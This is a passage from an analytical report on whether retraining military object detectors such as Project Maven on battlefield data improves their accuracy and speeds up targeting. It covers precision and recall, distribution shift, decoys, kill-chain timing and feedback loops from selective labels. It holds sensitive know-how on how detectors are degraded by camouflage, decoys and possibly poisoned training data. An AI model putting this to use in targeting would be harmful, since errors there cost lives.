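The last two rows involve no retraining. Raising the minimum score for an alarm increases precision almost as much as retraining did, but the detector misses ten more vehicles. Higher precision is therefore weak evidence of a better model unless recall stayed the same. Using the unchanged detector on a road full of tanks raises precision to 83%, so a test on footage with many targets will make any model look better.

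Officials mostly talk about "accuracy", which is the vaguest term. The original detector classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, which makes it 98% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate because only 100 of the objects are targets. The Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its software detects 70% of all enemy targets is recognisably a claim about recall, but it doesn't include the number of false alarms.

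A detector with low precision can still be useful. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a live American raid in which an early model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. At that stage, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. An analyst could still use them as hints about where to look, but they would be a terrible basis for choosing what to strike.

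### What changes between training and use

Training makes a detector rely on whatever patterns separated vehicles from their surroundings in the training images. If every tank in those images stood on pale, dusty ground, the detector will probably rely partly on a dark outline against a bright background. That contrast disappears in front of a forest, so the detector is more likely to miss the same tank there. This kind of difference between the training images and the images a detector processes in use is called distribution shift.

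Maven's models were trained mainly on drone video of the Middle East. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson, who covers national security for Bloomberg, says that once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the US military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%. Neither account defines its measure.

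Weather has a similar effect. Snow hides edges and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. In thermal images, a warm engine that stands out on a cold night may be hard to see against earth the sun has heated all day. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, developers of guidance software for Ukrainian drones say their products still react differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference.

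A new sensor can also make old training images a poor match for the footage it records. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes how this happened to the team behind Avengers. In early 2022, Russian columns were driving along Ukrainian roads, so the team trained its models on annotated footage from fixed roadside cameras. Then Russian forces left the north of the country, and equipment stopped moving freely along the roads. The labels were still correct, but the cameras no longer filmed much of interest. Drone video replaced the roadside footage and showed the equipment from other angles, at varying resolutions and sizes.

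The Avengers team concluded from experience that several small models, each trained for one kind of drone or image, analyse drone footage more accurately than a single large one. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, has also moved towards specialised models. According to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, its director, Frank Whitworth, said the number of models had risen a lot because each can suit a different situation. But a model trained for one camera over one kind of terrain has less varied training to draw on when either changes, so specialisation probably increases the need for retraining.

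### An enemy who adapts

Unlike the arrival of winter, changes in an enemy's appearance are a response to the detector. According to CSIS, Ukrainian and Russian forces both use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers respond by frequently retraining their models on new operational data.

Much of the measured improvement from retraining can be the recovery of lost performance. Suppose a detector finds 90% of enemy tanks in spring. Over the summer the enemy hangs nets on half of them, and the detector finds only 40% of those, so overall recall drops to 65%. Engineers retrain it on pictures of netted tanks, and the new version finds 85% of the netted tanks and 90% of the bare ones, or 87.5% overall. The engineers can truthfully report a gain of 22.5 percentage points, although the detector finds a slightly smaller share of tanks than it did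 in spring. The retraining was still worthwhile, because recall would otherwise have stayed at 65%. But adding up the gains from successive rounds without subtracting the losses in between would greatly overstate the model's performance.

Decoys lower precision instead. Suppose the enemy places 50 inflatable tanks in the district, and the retrained detector from the table, which had 90 correct detections and 99 false alarms, reports 45 of them. Precision falls from 48% to 38%, which erases more than half of the gain from retraining. The enemy needs no access to the training data to do this, though it may also try to corrupt that data.

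Old footage loses value as the enemy adapts, but rarely all of it. The pictures of bare tanks from spring do little to help a detector find netted ones, but they still help it find the half without nets, and the enemy may take the nets off again. Engineers therefore usually mix old and new examples, since a network trained only on the new ones can get worse at the old task. The loss is steepest for features the enemy can change easily, such as paint, netting and parking places, and smaller for those that change much more slowly, such as the length of a tank's hull.

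Russia has its own feedback loop. Hunder, reporting for Reuters, writes that Russia has advertised AI target recognition in its Lancet strike drones, which have destroyed many Ukrainian armoured vehicles. Ukrainian crews therefore also have reason to change how they hide their guns, and when they do, Russia's recordings become outdated too. It is much harder to establish how often Russia retrains its models, and on how much footage, than it is for Ukraine. Limited storage has held back Russia's collection of footage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which covers both countries' drones as of June 2025, notes that people still have to modify and train such models before they work in new or complex environments. Neither side then had software that adapted to the other's actions on its own.

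### Maven's first weeks in the field

Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (December 2017), originally a Defense One story, reports the most famous claim about retraining in the field. In a trial at an undisclosed place in the Middle East, Maven's software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone. It identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team refined the algorithm six times in roughly eight days, and analysts corrected its mistakes to help it learn.

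If both figures measure the same thing, the share of wrong identifications halved in a few days. But only officials vouch for the figures, which don't show how many objects the software missed. The article also doesn't mention a fixed set of test images. Without one, easier scenes in the second week would have raised the figure even if the weights hadn't changed. The updates may also have changed more than the weights.

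The trial also began with distribution shift, because the team had trained its models on thousands of hours of archived drone video and then deployed them in an area that looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the area had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the earlier videos, and that this was why refinement in the first five days mattered so much. Without the model's score on the archived footage, outsiders can't tell whether 80% exceeded that score or was only a partial recovery.

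Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that same month, called the project's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from its users. He wrote that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, with a target of a million by the end of January. Developers gave analysts unfinished versions while the labelling was still under way, and learned early from their comments when they were on the wrong track. This is good evidence that user feedback shaped the software, but Allen gives no measurements of its accuracy.

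People closer to the first deployments later gave a less flattering account. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, which General Richard Clarke co-wrote while he commanded US Special Operations Command, describes rudimentary algorithms that produced many false detections and were only around 50% accurate. Early attempts to retrain them at remote bases using user feedback were "fraught with shortcomings", partly because the algorithms didn't integrate well with older systems. These admissions are more credible than the praise because Clarke had every reason to present his command's project well. Kraus, citing Manson's book, writes that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it.

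The 50% and 80% figures may be compatible, since they could come from different units, places or ways of counting. *Big Data at War* also shows why a week of quick refinements was exceptional. Maven's engineers got fresh footage for a full round of training by buying hard drives and mailing them to units in the field, which filled them and sent them to Florida. Staff there copied, sorted and labelled the material before it went to a laboratory. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any one time.

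### Snow, tanks and ships

The best public evidence that retraining on operational data helps comes from Maven's use in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the American models could not recognise tanks or detect objects in snow, Manson told The Wire China. They also failed to distinguish intact tanks from those whose turrets had been blown off, so they were useless for battle damage assessment. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The team gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the algorithms' suppliers retrain them, after which the scores "started to come back up".

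Manson doesn't say how far they rose, and she stresses that the process took time. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that staff called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and that retraining happened overnight. Both descriptions can be true, because training can take one night once someone has collected and labelled images of the relevant tanks in similar snow. *Point, click, destroy* gives 10,000 accurately labelled images as a typical requirement for a single algorithm.

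By May 2022, Kraus reports, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. It shared 70 on some days with Maven's help and 267 on its busiest. These counts don't measure accuracy, since more satellites or analysts would also have raised them. Part of any improvement in accuracy could also have come from the imagery rather than retraining, because even an unchanged detector has good precision on a column of tanks on a road (the last row of the table).

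The account of Maven in Ukraine is still stronger evidence than the 2017 trial. Manson is a journalist who conducted hundreds of interviews, and she reports the collapse as well as the recovery. Retraining also addressed a known cause of the collapse, since the models hadn't been trained on Russian tanks or Ukrainian winter conditions. But her figures come from interviews, and no published test supports them. They show that performance recovered, but not that the retrained models did better in Ukraine than the original ones had in the desert.

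Many errors seem to have remained. *The world this wiki*, a personal website with notes on Maven, states that Maven still produced about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it was deployed in Ukraine. The figure is second-hand, so it may be unreliable. If it is right, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about a thousand false detections.

The US military has since tried to avoid the problem by collecting images before a war. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. In a 2025 demonstration to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model recognised a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the models run on video from vessels with a single camera, where one drop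 of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Retraining can teach a model to cope with blurred pictures up to a point, but it can't supply what the camera didn't record, so a second lens may help more.

A reliable score for a model would not show how it compares with the analysts who did the work before. Maven's team had no baseline for human performance and found it hard to tell whether the algorithms were better or worse. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software can scan far more territory than people could and leave them to check what it finds. That is a reasonable defence of using a mediocre detector, but it doesn't show how much retraining improves one.

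The public has to rely mostly on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven, for information about how well recent versions perform. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the software distinguishes objects from non-objects with "high accuracy".

### The hit rates of guided drones

The most quoted figures for Ukraine are larger, but they measure something other than retraining. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had made its drones three to four times as likely to hit Russian targets by equipping them with publicly available AI models retrained on its own combat data. The figure comes from Bondar's study for CSIS, but Bondar attributes the rise in the success rate, from 10–20% to 70–80%, to autonomous navigation, which removes the need for constant manual control and a stable radio link.

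A pilot flying a small attack drone by hand sees the picture with a delay, has to correct for wind and may lose the signal to jamming in the last few hundred metres. Once the pilot has chosen a target, guidance software steers the drone through the final approach. With the VGI-9, which manufacturers describe as one of the most widely used systems, the pilot finds and confirms the target, then locks the software onto it. Software that follows a selected patch of the picture doesn't need to recognise a tank, so it can hit one without any training on combat footage. Another system in the CSIS study, ZIR, recognises targets by itself, from infantry to air defence systems, but its developers trained it on open-source data.

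The size of the gain also depends on which pilots are used for comparison. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance. The 70–80% rate with guidance is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. The definition of success is also generous. Crews expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armour is weakest. The rates also come from interviews, and crews may save the more expensive guided drones for targets they expect to hit, which would raise the guided rate further.

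To separate the effect of retraining from that of adding machine vision, a test would have to compare similar missions flown in three groups: one under manual control, one with guidance software before retraining, and one with the same software after retraining on combat footage. Suppose, using invented rates, that the groups succeeded 15%, 65% and 75% of the time. Adding machine vision would then account for 50 of the 60 percentage points gained, and retraining for 10. It would still be accurate to report that drones with retrained software hit five times as often as manually controlled drones. The published figures don't rule out a split like this, or one in which retraining contributes nothing.

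The clearest gain from retraining in the CSIS study comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects low-flying drones and missiles and classifies them by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on it. The team then updates every station remotely, and the whole network can recognise a sound it previously had no class for. This task is simpler than finding a tank under a camouflage net, and the company can check by ear whether the retraining worked.

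Zvook's quoted false positive rate of 1.6% is harder to interpret. It could mean that 1.6% of alerts are wrong, which would be excellent, or that 1.6% of all passing cars, birds and voices trigger an alert, which would give air defence crews a great many false warnings.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that real-world data "significantly improves" the accuracy of target recognition, but gives no figure. It could publish one for image detectors, because the Avengers team keeps a validation set that doesn't overlap with its training data. For a given type of tank, the set includes examples in different colours, in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets. Running the old and new versions of a detector on those images, at equal recall, would measure the effect of retraining. The team would also need to keep adding recent pictures, because a new version can still do well on pictures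 of tanks from last winter but miss the tanks in use this winter.

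## Whether a better model makes targeting faster

A retrained detector that beats the old version in tests at equal recall may still not shorten the time a unit takes to strike a launcher, because people and other software do most of the work after the find step. "Faster" also has three meanings in targeting, and a unit can get faster in one sense without getting faster in the others.

### Three meanings of speed

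Latency is the time one target takes to pass through the kill chain. Throughput is the number of targets a unit handles in an hour. Adaptation time is the time from the enemy's first use of a new tactic to the day units receive a model trained to handle it.

A targeting cell that needs 60 minutes for each target and works on ten at once handles ten an hour. If a second team of the same size joins, throughput doubles to 20 an hour, but each target still takes 60 minutes. If the cell instead cuts latency to 30 minutes per target but loses staff and can work on only five at once, throughput stays at ten an hour.

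Adaptation time depends largely on how often engineers release new versions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers and developers worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production. If a fix has to wait for the regular cycle, an enemy tactic that appears the day after a release goes unanswered for about three months. Urgent fixes can come sooner. When soldiers noticed an algorithm did worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it quickly.

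A new model can also speed up the kill chain but take longer to adapt. For example, a larger detector might find tanks sooner but need three weeks of testing before each release, compared with one week for the old detector.

### A time budget for one strike

The times below are invented. In the middle column, the find step is ten times faster, as it might be with an excellent detector. In the last column, the target step, which includes approval, also takes half as long.

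| Step | Original chain | Find ten times faster | Target step also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 30 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Fix | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Track | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Target, including approval | 15 min | 15 min | 7.5 min |
| Engage | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Assess | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 60 min | 33 min | 25.5 min |

A tenfold gain in the longest step doesn't even halve the total. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

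new total = old total × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 0.5 and s is 10, so the chain takes 60 × 0.55, or 33 minutes. Even if the detector found the launcher instantly, the chain would still take 30 minutes.

The target step's share of the chain's time grows from 25% to 45%. A second tenfold improvement in the find step would save only another 2.7 minutes, while halving the target step would save 7.5. Once detection is fast, a commander who wants a faster chain has reason to shorten approval, which affects the time left for human review.

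The time saved depends on how the hour was divided among the steps. If the target step took 30 minutes and the find step 15, making the find step ten times faster would cut the total only to 46.5 minutes.

Retraining can also save analysts time by reducing false alarms. In the earlier example, the original detector produced 288 alarms for 90 real vehicles, and the retrained one produced 189 for the same 90. If an analyst spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes about 95 minutes instead of 144, and the analyst confirms 57 vehicles an hour instead of 37.5. Retraining therefore increases the analyst's throughput, though the drone may take just as long to fly over the right farm.

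### Maven's staffing and output figures

The best-known figure about Maven, that 20 people can do the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco's study. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because the smaller cell equalled the larger one, the comparison shows a reduction in staff but no improvement in latency or throughput for the cell as a whole.

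Probasco doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. The corps' exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a war, with the satellites, networks and computers of its time. The study also came from an agreement among the corps, CSET and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, under which the corps supplied data from Maven and access to training. Few outsiders get that much access, but other researchers can't check the comparison without the corps' data. A large saving in staff is plausible, but a ratio of exactly one to a hundred is much less certain.

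Another common comparison comes from Katrina Manson's February 2024 report in Bloomberg Businessweek. One user told her that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This estimate covers one person's work at one step in the chain, and "as many as" suggests a good hour rather than an average one. Fewer false alarms could produce a gain this large, but so could an interface that requires one click instead of five. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the 80 targets were valid.

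The figure of 1,000 an hour began as an ambition. Probasco wrote in 2024 that army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions. C4ISRNET called it the "ultimate goal" the same month. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, still told an intelligence conference that it was a "new vision" army leaders were trying to meet, according to Breaking Defense. But in March 2026 he said that Maven "can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations per hour", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), which cites The Register.

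The hope had become a capability, now counted in recommendations rather than decisions. A soldier who dismisses a haystack as a target has made a decision, while software that proposes a weapon for a launcher has made a recommendation. Software can produce thousands of recommendations without anyone striking more targets.

Claims about latency tend to cover only part of the chain. General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps told an audience in 2024 that a "target pass" took under a minute. He said Scarlet Dragon began as an exercise in using AI to identify possible targets in imagery and then passing them digitally to "a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). A quick handover doesn't necessarily shorten the search before it. Whitworth gives a broader example, an exercise in which a targeting cell's time from sensing to engagement fell from hours to minutes. Neither officer separated the effect of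 the detector from that of the digital connection.

### The target counts from Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Defense One (2026) traces the count to fact sheets and statements by US military units. The first targets included headquarters, air defences, missile sites, ships and submarines. Many of these stay in one place or are hard to hide. General Caine called the opening attack the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

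The day's total therefore measures how many strikes the US military could carry out at once, most of them presumably prepared in advance. It is very weak evidence of how long Maven took to find a target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier count for comparison.

Later totals allow a rough check. US Central Command (CENTCOM) counted more than 1,250 targets after two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Israel National News reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put the total at nearly 2,000 in just under 100 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days. Later editions give more than 11,000 by 28 March and more than 13,000 by 6 April.

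| Period | Total at the end | New targets per day, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Days 3–4 | 2,000 | 375 |
| Days 5–13 | 6,000 | 440 |
| Days 14–29 | 11,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 13,000 | 220 |

Most of these totals are lower limits, so the daily rates are approximate. But the pace fell by about three-quarters on the second day, even though US forces had the same software. Prepared target lists, aircraft, crews and munitions probably affected the pace more than Maven did.

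The later rates are more informative about ongoing targeting, because some of the targets must have been new. Manson thinks many were moving and had not been on any earlier list. She has reported that the campaign used Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that Claude sped up decisions rather than finding targets in images. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with the strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven on classified networks rose 89% from one month to the next. The increase shows that staff relied on the system, but not how many targets they would have struck without it.

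### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force came closer to controlled tests in 2025 with a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first was in April. In July, seven teams of developers watched battle management crews work unaided, then built tools for one function, which was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target.

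The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A commander can carry out very few of those, so the software's speed at similar accuracy is more useful than the number of options.

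If choosing a weapon takes four of the 15 minutes in the target step, cutting that to ten seconds would shorten the original chain only slightly, from 60 minutes to about 56.

The September experiment, DASH 3, gave people and software larger problems, such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official account, reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the machines were "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes rather than less than one.

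The contest favoured the software in several ways, most of which Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the company behind the 97% result had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the text into a form its tool could process. The headline comparison is also between the best machine and typical human performance.

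None of the industry tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions". Someone has to find and repair the other 20%, so a fair comparison would include the time those repairs take.

DASH is good evidence that software can speed up parts of planning, but it didn't test the feedback loop. The published accounts describe tools that developers built in weeks and supplied with briefing documents, without retraining them on combat records.

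### From more data to faster targeting

Military officials often present the step from data to speed as obvious. In Graham (2023), in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, Colonel Chris Anderson describes Project Linchpin, a US Army program to deliver models to the units that need them and "create a feedback loop so we can keep retraining those models". Speakers at the same meeting expected AI and a modernised network to let commanders decide far more quickly than their opponents. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

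1. Operations supply more usable records.
2. Retraining on these records makes the detector better.
3. A better detector saves time in the step where people use it.
4. That step takes up a large part of the chain.
5. The later steps can handle the additional targets.

Ukraine's archive supports the claim about records, although most armed forces keep or label little of their footage. Retraining has clearly restored detectors that failed in new conditions, as in Ukraine in 2022, but there is less evidence that it makes them better than they were before they failed.

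Whether a better detector saves time depends on how it improved. Fewer false alarms save analysts time directly. Higher recall can add time, because a detector that finds more vehicles gives staff more to examine. The additional detections may well justify the extra work.

How long the find step takes depends on the target. When launchers are hidden in woods, finding them takes up most of the targeting time. A better detector would save almost no time against a headquarters that has stood at the same address for ten years, because finding it takes almost no time already.

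The argument that a better model makes targeting faster is weakest where it assumes that the later steps can keep up. Suppose one approval cell can handle four targets an hour and a faster detector sends it ten. After four hours, 40 targets have arrived, the cell has dealt with 16, and 24 are waiting. The next one will wait six hours unless staff move it up the queue, so better detection has increased latency. Staff can avoid this by ranking targets well, adding approvers, or spending less time on each target, but retraining the detector does none of these things.

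Army officers didn't claim that retraining would be enough. At the meeting where Anderson spoke, Colonel Matt Paul said the Army was also developing better sensor processing, digital control of fire support and a resilient, secure and fast network.

### Retrained models or joined databases

Much of Maven's advantage seems to come from putting information in one place. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, as saying that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. These figures are almost certainly rough estimates. If they were right, then in a task that took 100 minutes, making the analysis ten times faster would save 2.7 minutes, while making the gathering ten times faster would save about 87.

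Stanley described the same problem in March 2026. Staff had worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports his later count of "six, eight, ten" replaced systems. Joining the systems saves time even if every detector keeps its old weights. It also lets more people work from the same information. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

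Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military testing, compared with about 84% for human analysts. So the users who praised Maven's speed that year were working with a model that was no better than people at recognising objects.

In 2026, CSET similarly found that access to data, rather than software development, was the main obstacle to using AI in resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning daily air missions. Much of the information existed only in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets.

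Joining databases can't explain all of the gain in speed, however. A commercial satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. A better screen layout wouldn't let analysts get through that much material. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, a former head of CENTCOM, said his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. His account supports the Maven team's argument that software can search far more territory than people could.

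An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Manson the most generous estimate of how much the models themselves speed up targeting. CSIS repeats it as a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. It is unclear from the account which speed rose. In the time budget, making only the find step ten times as fast makes the whole chain 1.8 times as fast.

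Even if computer vision does produce a tenfold gain, that gain would come from having a detector at all, and retraining the detector has a narrower effect. Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. In the budget, switching off the detector would lengthen the chain from 33 minutes to 60, and retraining it for the new conditions would cut those 27 minutes again. Retraining may therefore matter most for keeping the speed that units already had.

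The percentage contributed by each cause can't be calculated from public data. Connected systems probably account for most of the reduction in handling time, and detectors for most of the increase in how much imagery a force can search. An exercise could isolate the effect of retraining by giving the same crews the same screens and data feeds, with last quarter's detector for half of the targets and the new one for the rest.

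### Faster strikes and military success

Speed matters against a target that will soon leave. A launcher that parks for 40 minutes escapes if the kill chain takes 58 minutes to complete the engage step, but not if it takes 31. Manson says that in the early months of the war in Ukraine, sometimes only seconds passed between Americans detecting a target and Ukrainians moving to strike it.

Jon Bateman, who interviewed her for the Carnegie Endowment, argues more broadly that drones have been important in keeping Ukraine sovereign, despite widespread unease about them, and that AI might likewise help Taiwan hold out against an invasion for a month or two. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, hopes that large numbers of drones would gain about a month, enough for other American forces to arrive and for diplomacy to work. For a defender who only needs to hold out that long,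 destroying landing ships faster could decide the outcome.

*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that armed forces confuse efficiency, which saves time and labour, with efficacy, which achieves the purpose of the war. During the Vietnam War, the United States attacked North Vietnamese supply lines using computer-processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, with mild success at best. American precision strikes in Iraq failed to eliminate senior leaders and killed more than 100 bystanders. In Afghanistan, years of industrial-scale targeting did not prevent the insurgents from retaking the country.

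Efficient targeting was not enough to win in these cases, though Ukraine might have lost more ground without it. The cases are evidence against measuring success by the number of targets struck, a habit that Bateman compares to the body counts of earlier wars. A total of 13,000 targets doesn't show whether Iran could still launch missiles, or whether its leaders had become more willing to accept American terms.

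Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster. Stanley later said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its munitions inventory, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). If a force is going to run out of missiles before its enemy runs out of launchers, a shorter kill chain only makes it run out sooner. The case for speed is therefore strongest for a defender who needs to destroy a limited number of fleeting targets, and weakest in a long war against an enemy who can replace its losses.

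## How errors enter the records and return through retraining

Suppose the burnt chassis on the road near the farm belonged to a crane lorry, but the analyst, with ten minutes and a smoky picture, entered "launcher destroyed". If engineers later use that entry as a label, training will shift the detector's weights so that crane lorries score higher as launchers. The next version then flags more of them, crews strike some, and analysts in a hurry may enter those as launchers too. Even without bad faith, each round can add records that agree with the original mistake, making the archive look more consistent as errors accumulate.

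### What nobody looked at

Records can also mislead by omission. When a detector flags a launcher and a crew strikes it, someone usually looks at the result and the archive gains a labelled example, but a launcher the detector misses usually adds nothing to the archive. Labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to act on are called selective labels. Banks have the same problem with loans, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money.

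Suppose an enemy hides 100 launchers in a district and the detector finds 60. Crews strike all 60, and analysts assess every strike correctly. The new training examples contain the 60 launchers that the detector could already find and none of the 40 it missed. Even though every label is correct, engineers who test the detector on these records will measure its recall as 100%, when its true recall is 60%.

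The clearest military case is the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. After the Gaza war of May 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, found that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. The institute's vice president later said he hoped Israel had corrected this. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in that war and that Israeli forces attacked half of them. There were no strike results to assess for the other half.

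Keeping rejected candidates, along with the reason for each rejection, is an easy remedy, but it doesn't help with launchers that nobody noticed. To find those, a force needs audits in which staff pick some places at random, send a drone there whatever the detector reported, and label everything in the picture, including the empty fields. The random selection applies only to surveillance, not to strikes. A brigade that is short of drones and under fire is unlikely to send one to a randomly chosen field. Audits would teach the most in areas covered by enemy air defences, where flying a drone is riskiest.

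### What a damage assessment confirms

A battle damage assessment estimates what the missile hit and what damage it did, but a detector's training labels need to record what the object was before the missile arrived. The explosion often destroys the evidence for that, so an assessment can be a poor label even though it is made with hindsight. For the crane lorry, a clear photograph from before the strike would be a better basis for the label than anything taken afterwards.

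The gap is wider for buildings and people. Pictures from before and after a strike can show that a house has lost its roof, so an analyst can correctly enter "destroyed", but they can't show whether the man who lived there belonged to an armed group. If engineers treat "destroyed" as confirmation that the house was a valid target, they are only repeating the recommendation that led to the strike.

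Independent assessment reduces this problem. An analyst who took no part in the strike examines evidence from a second sensor, without being told what the software recommended, and can answer "unknown". Suppose that of 100 strikes on supposed launchers, 60 clearly hit launchers, 10 clearly hit something else, and 30 are unclear. If the form has no "unknown" box, analysts will probably give their colleagues the benefit of the doubt and record 90 launchers, although the evidence supports only a range of 60 to 90. Engineers can leave the 30 unclear cases out of training, but these are likely to be the badly filmed ones, so the remaining labels would again come from a selective sample.

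Inspection on the ground would settle many of the 30 cases, but it is seldom possible behind enemy lines. Independent assessment also needs dedicated staff. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center policy report, that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risks of civilian harm. If fewer people outside the kill chain review strikes, the planners' judgement is more likely to enter the archive unchecked.

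### Models that shape their own training data

Engineers ordinarily assume that their choice of model doesn't affect the data it will meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their examples is a bank that forecasts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest because of it, and so makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the mix of data that arises while people use that model. Retraining in rounds then follows the rule

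next θ = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

Each model fits data that the previous model helped create. In targeting, the model can influence where drones fly, which objects crews strike and how the enemy hides, all of which affect the next set of records.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model's weights. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β is a limit on how fast the loss function's slope can change. The loss functions of large image detectors don't have the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even where it does apply, a stable model is only the best fit to the records that its own use generates, and it can be badly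 wrong about everything outside them.

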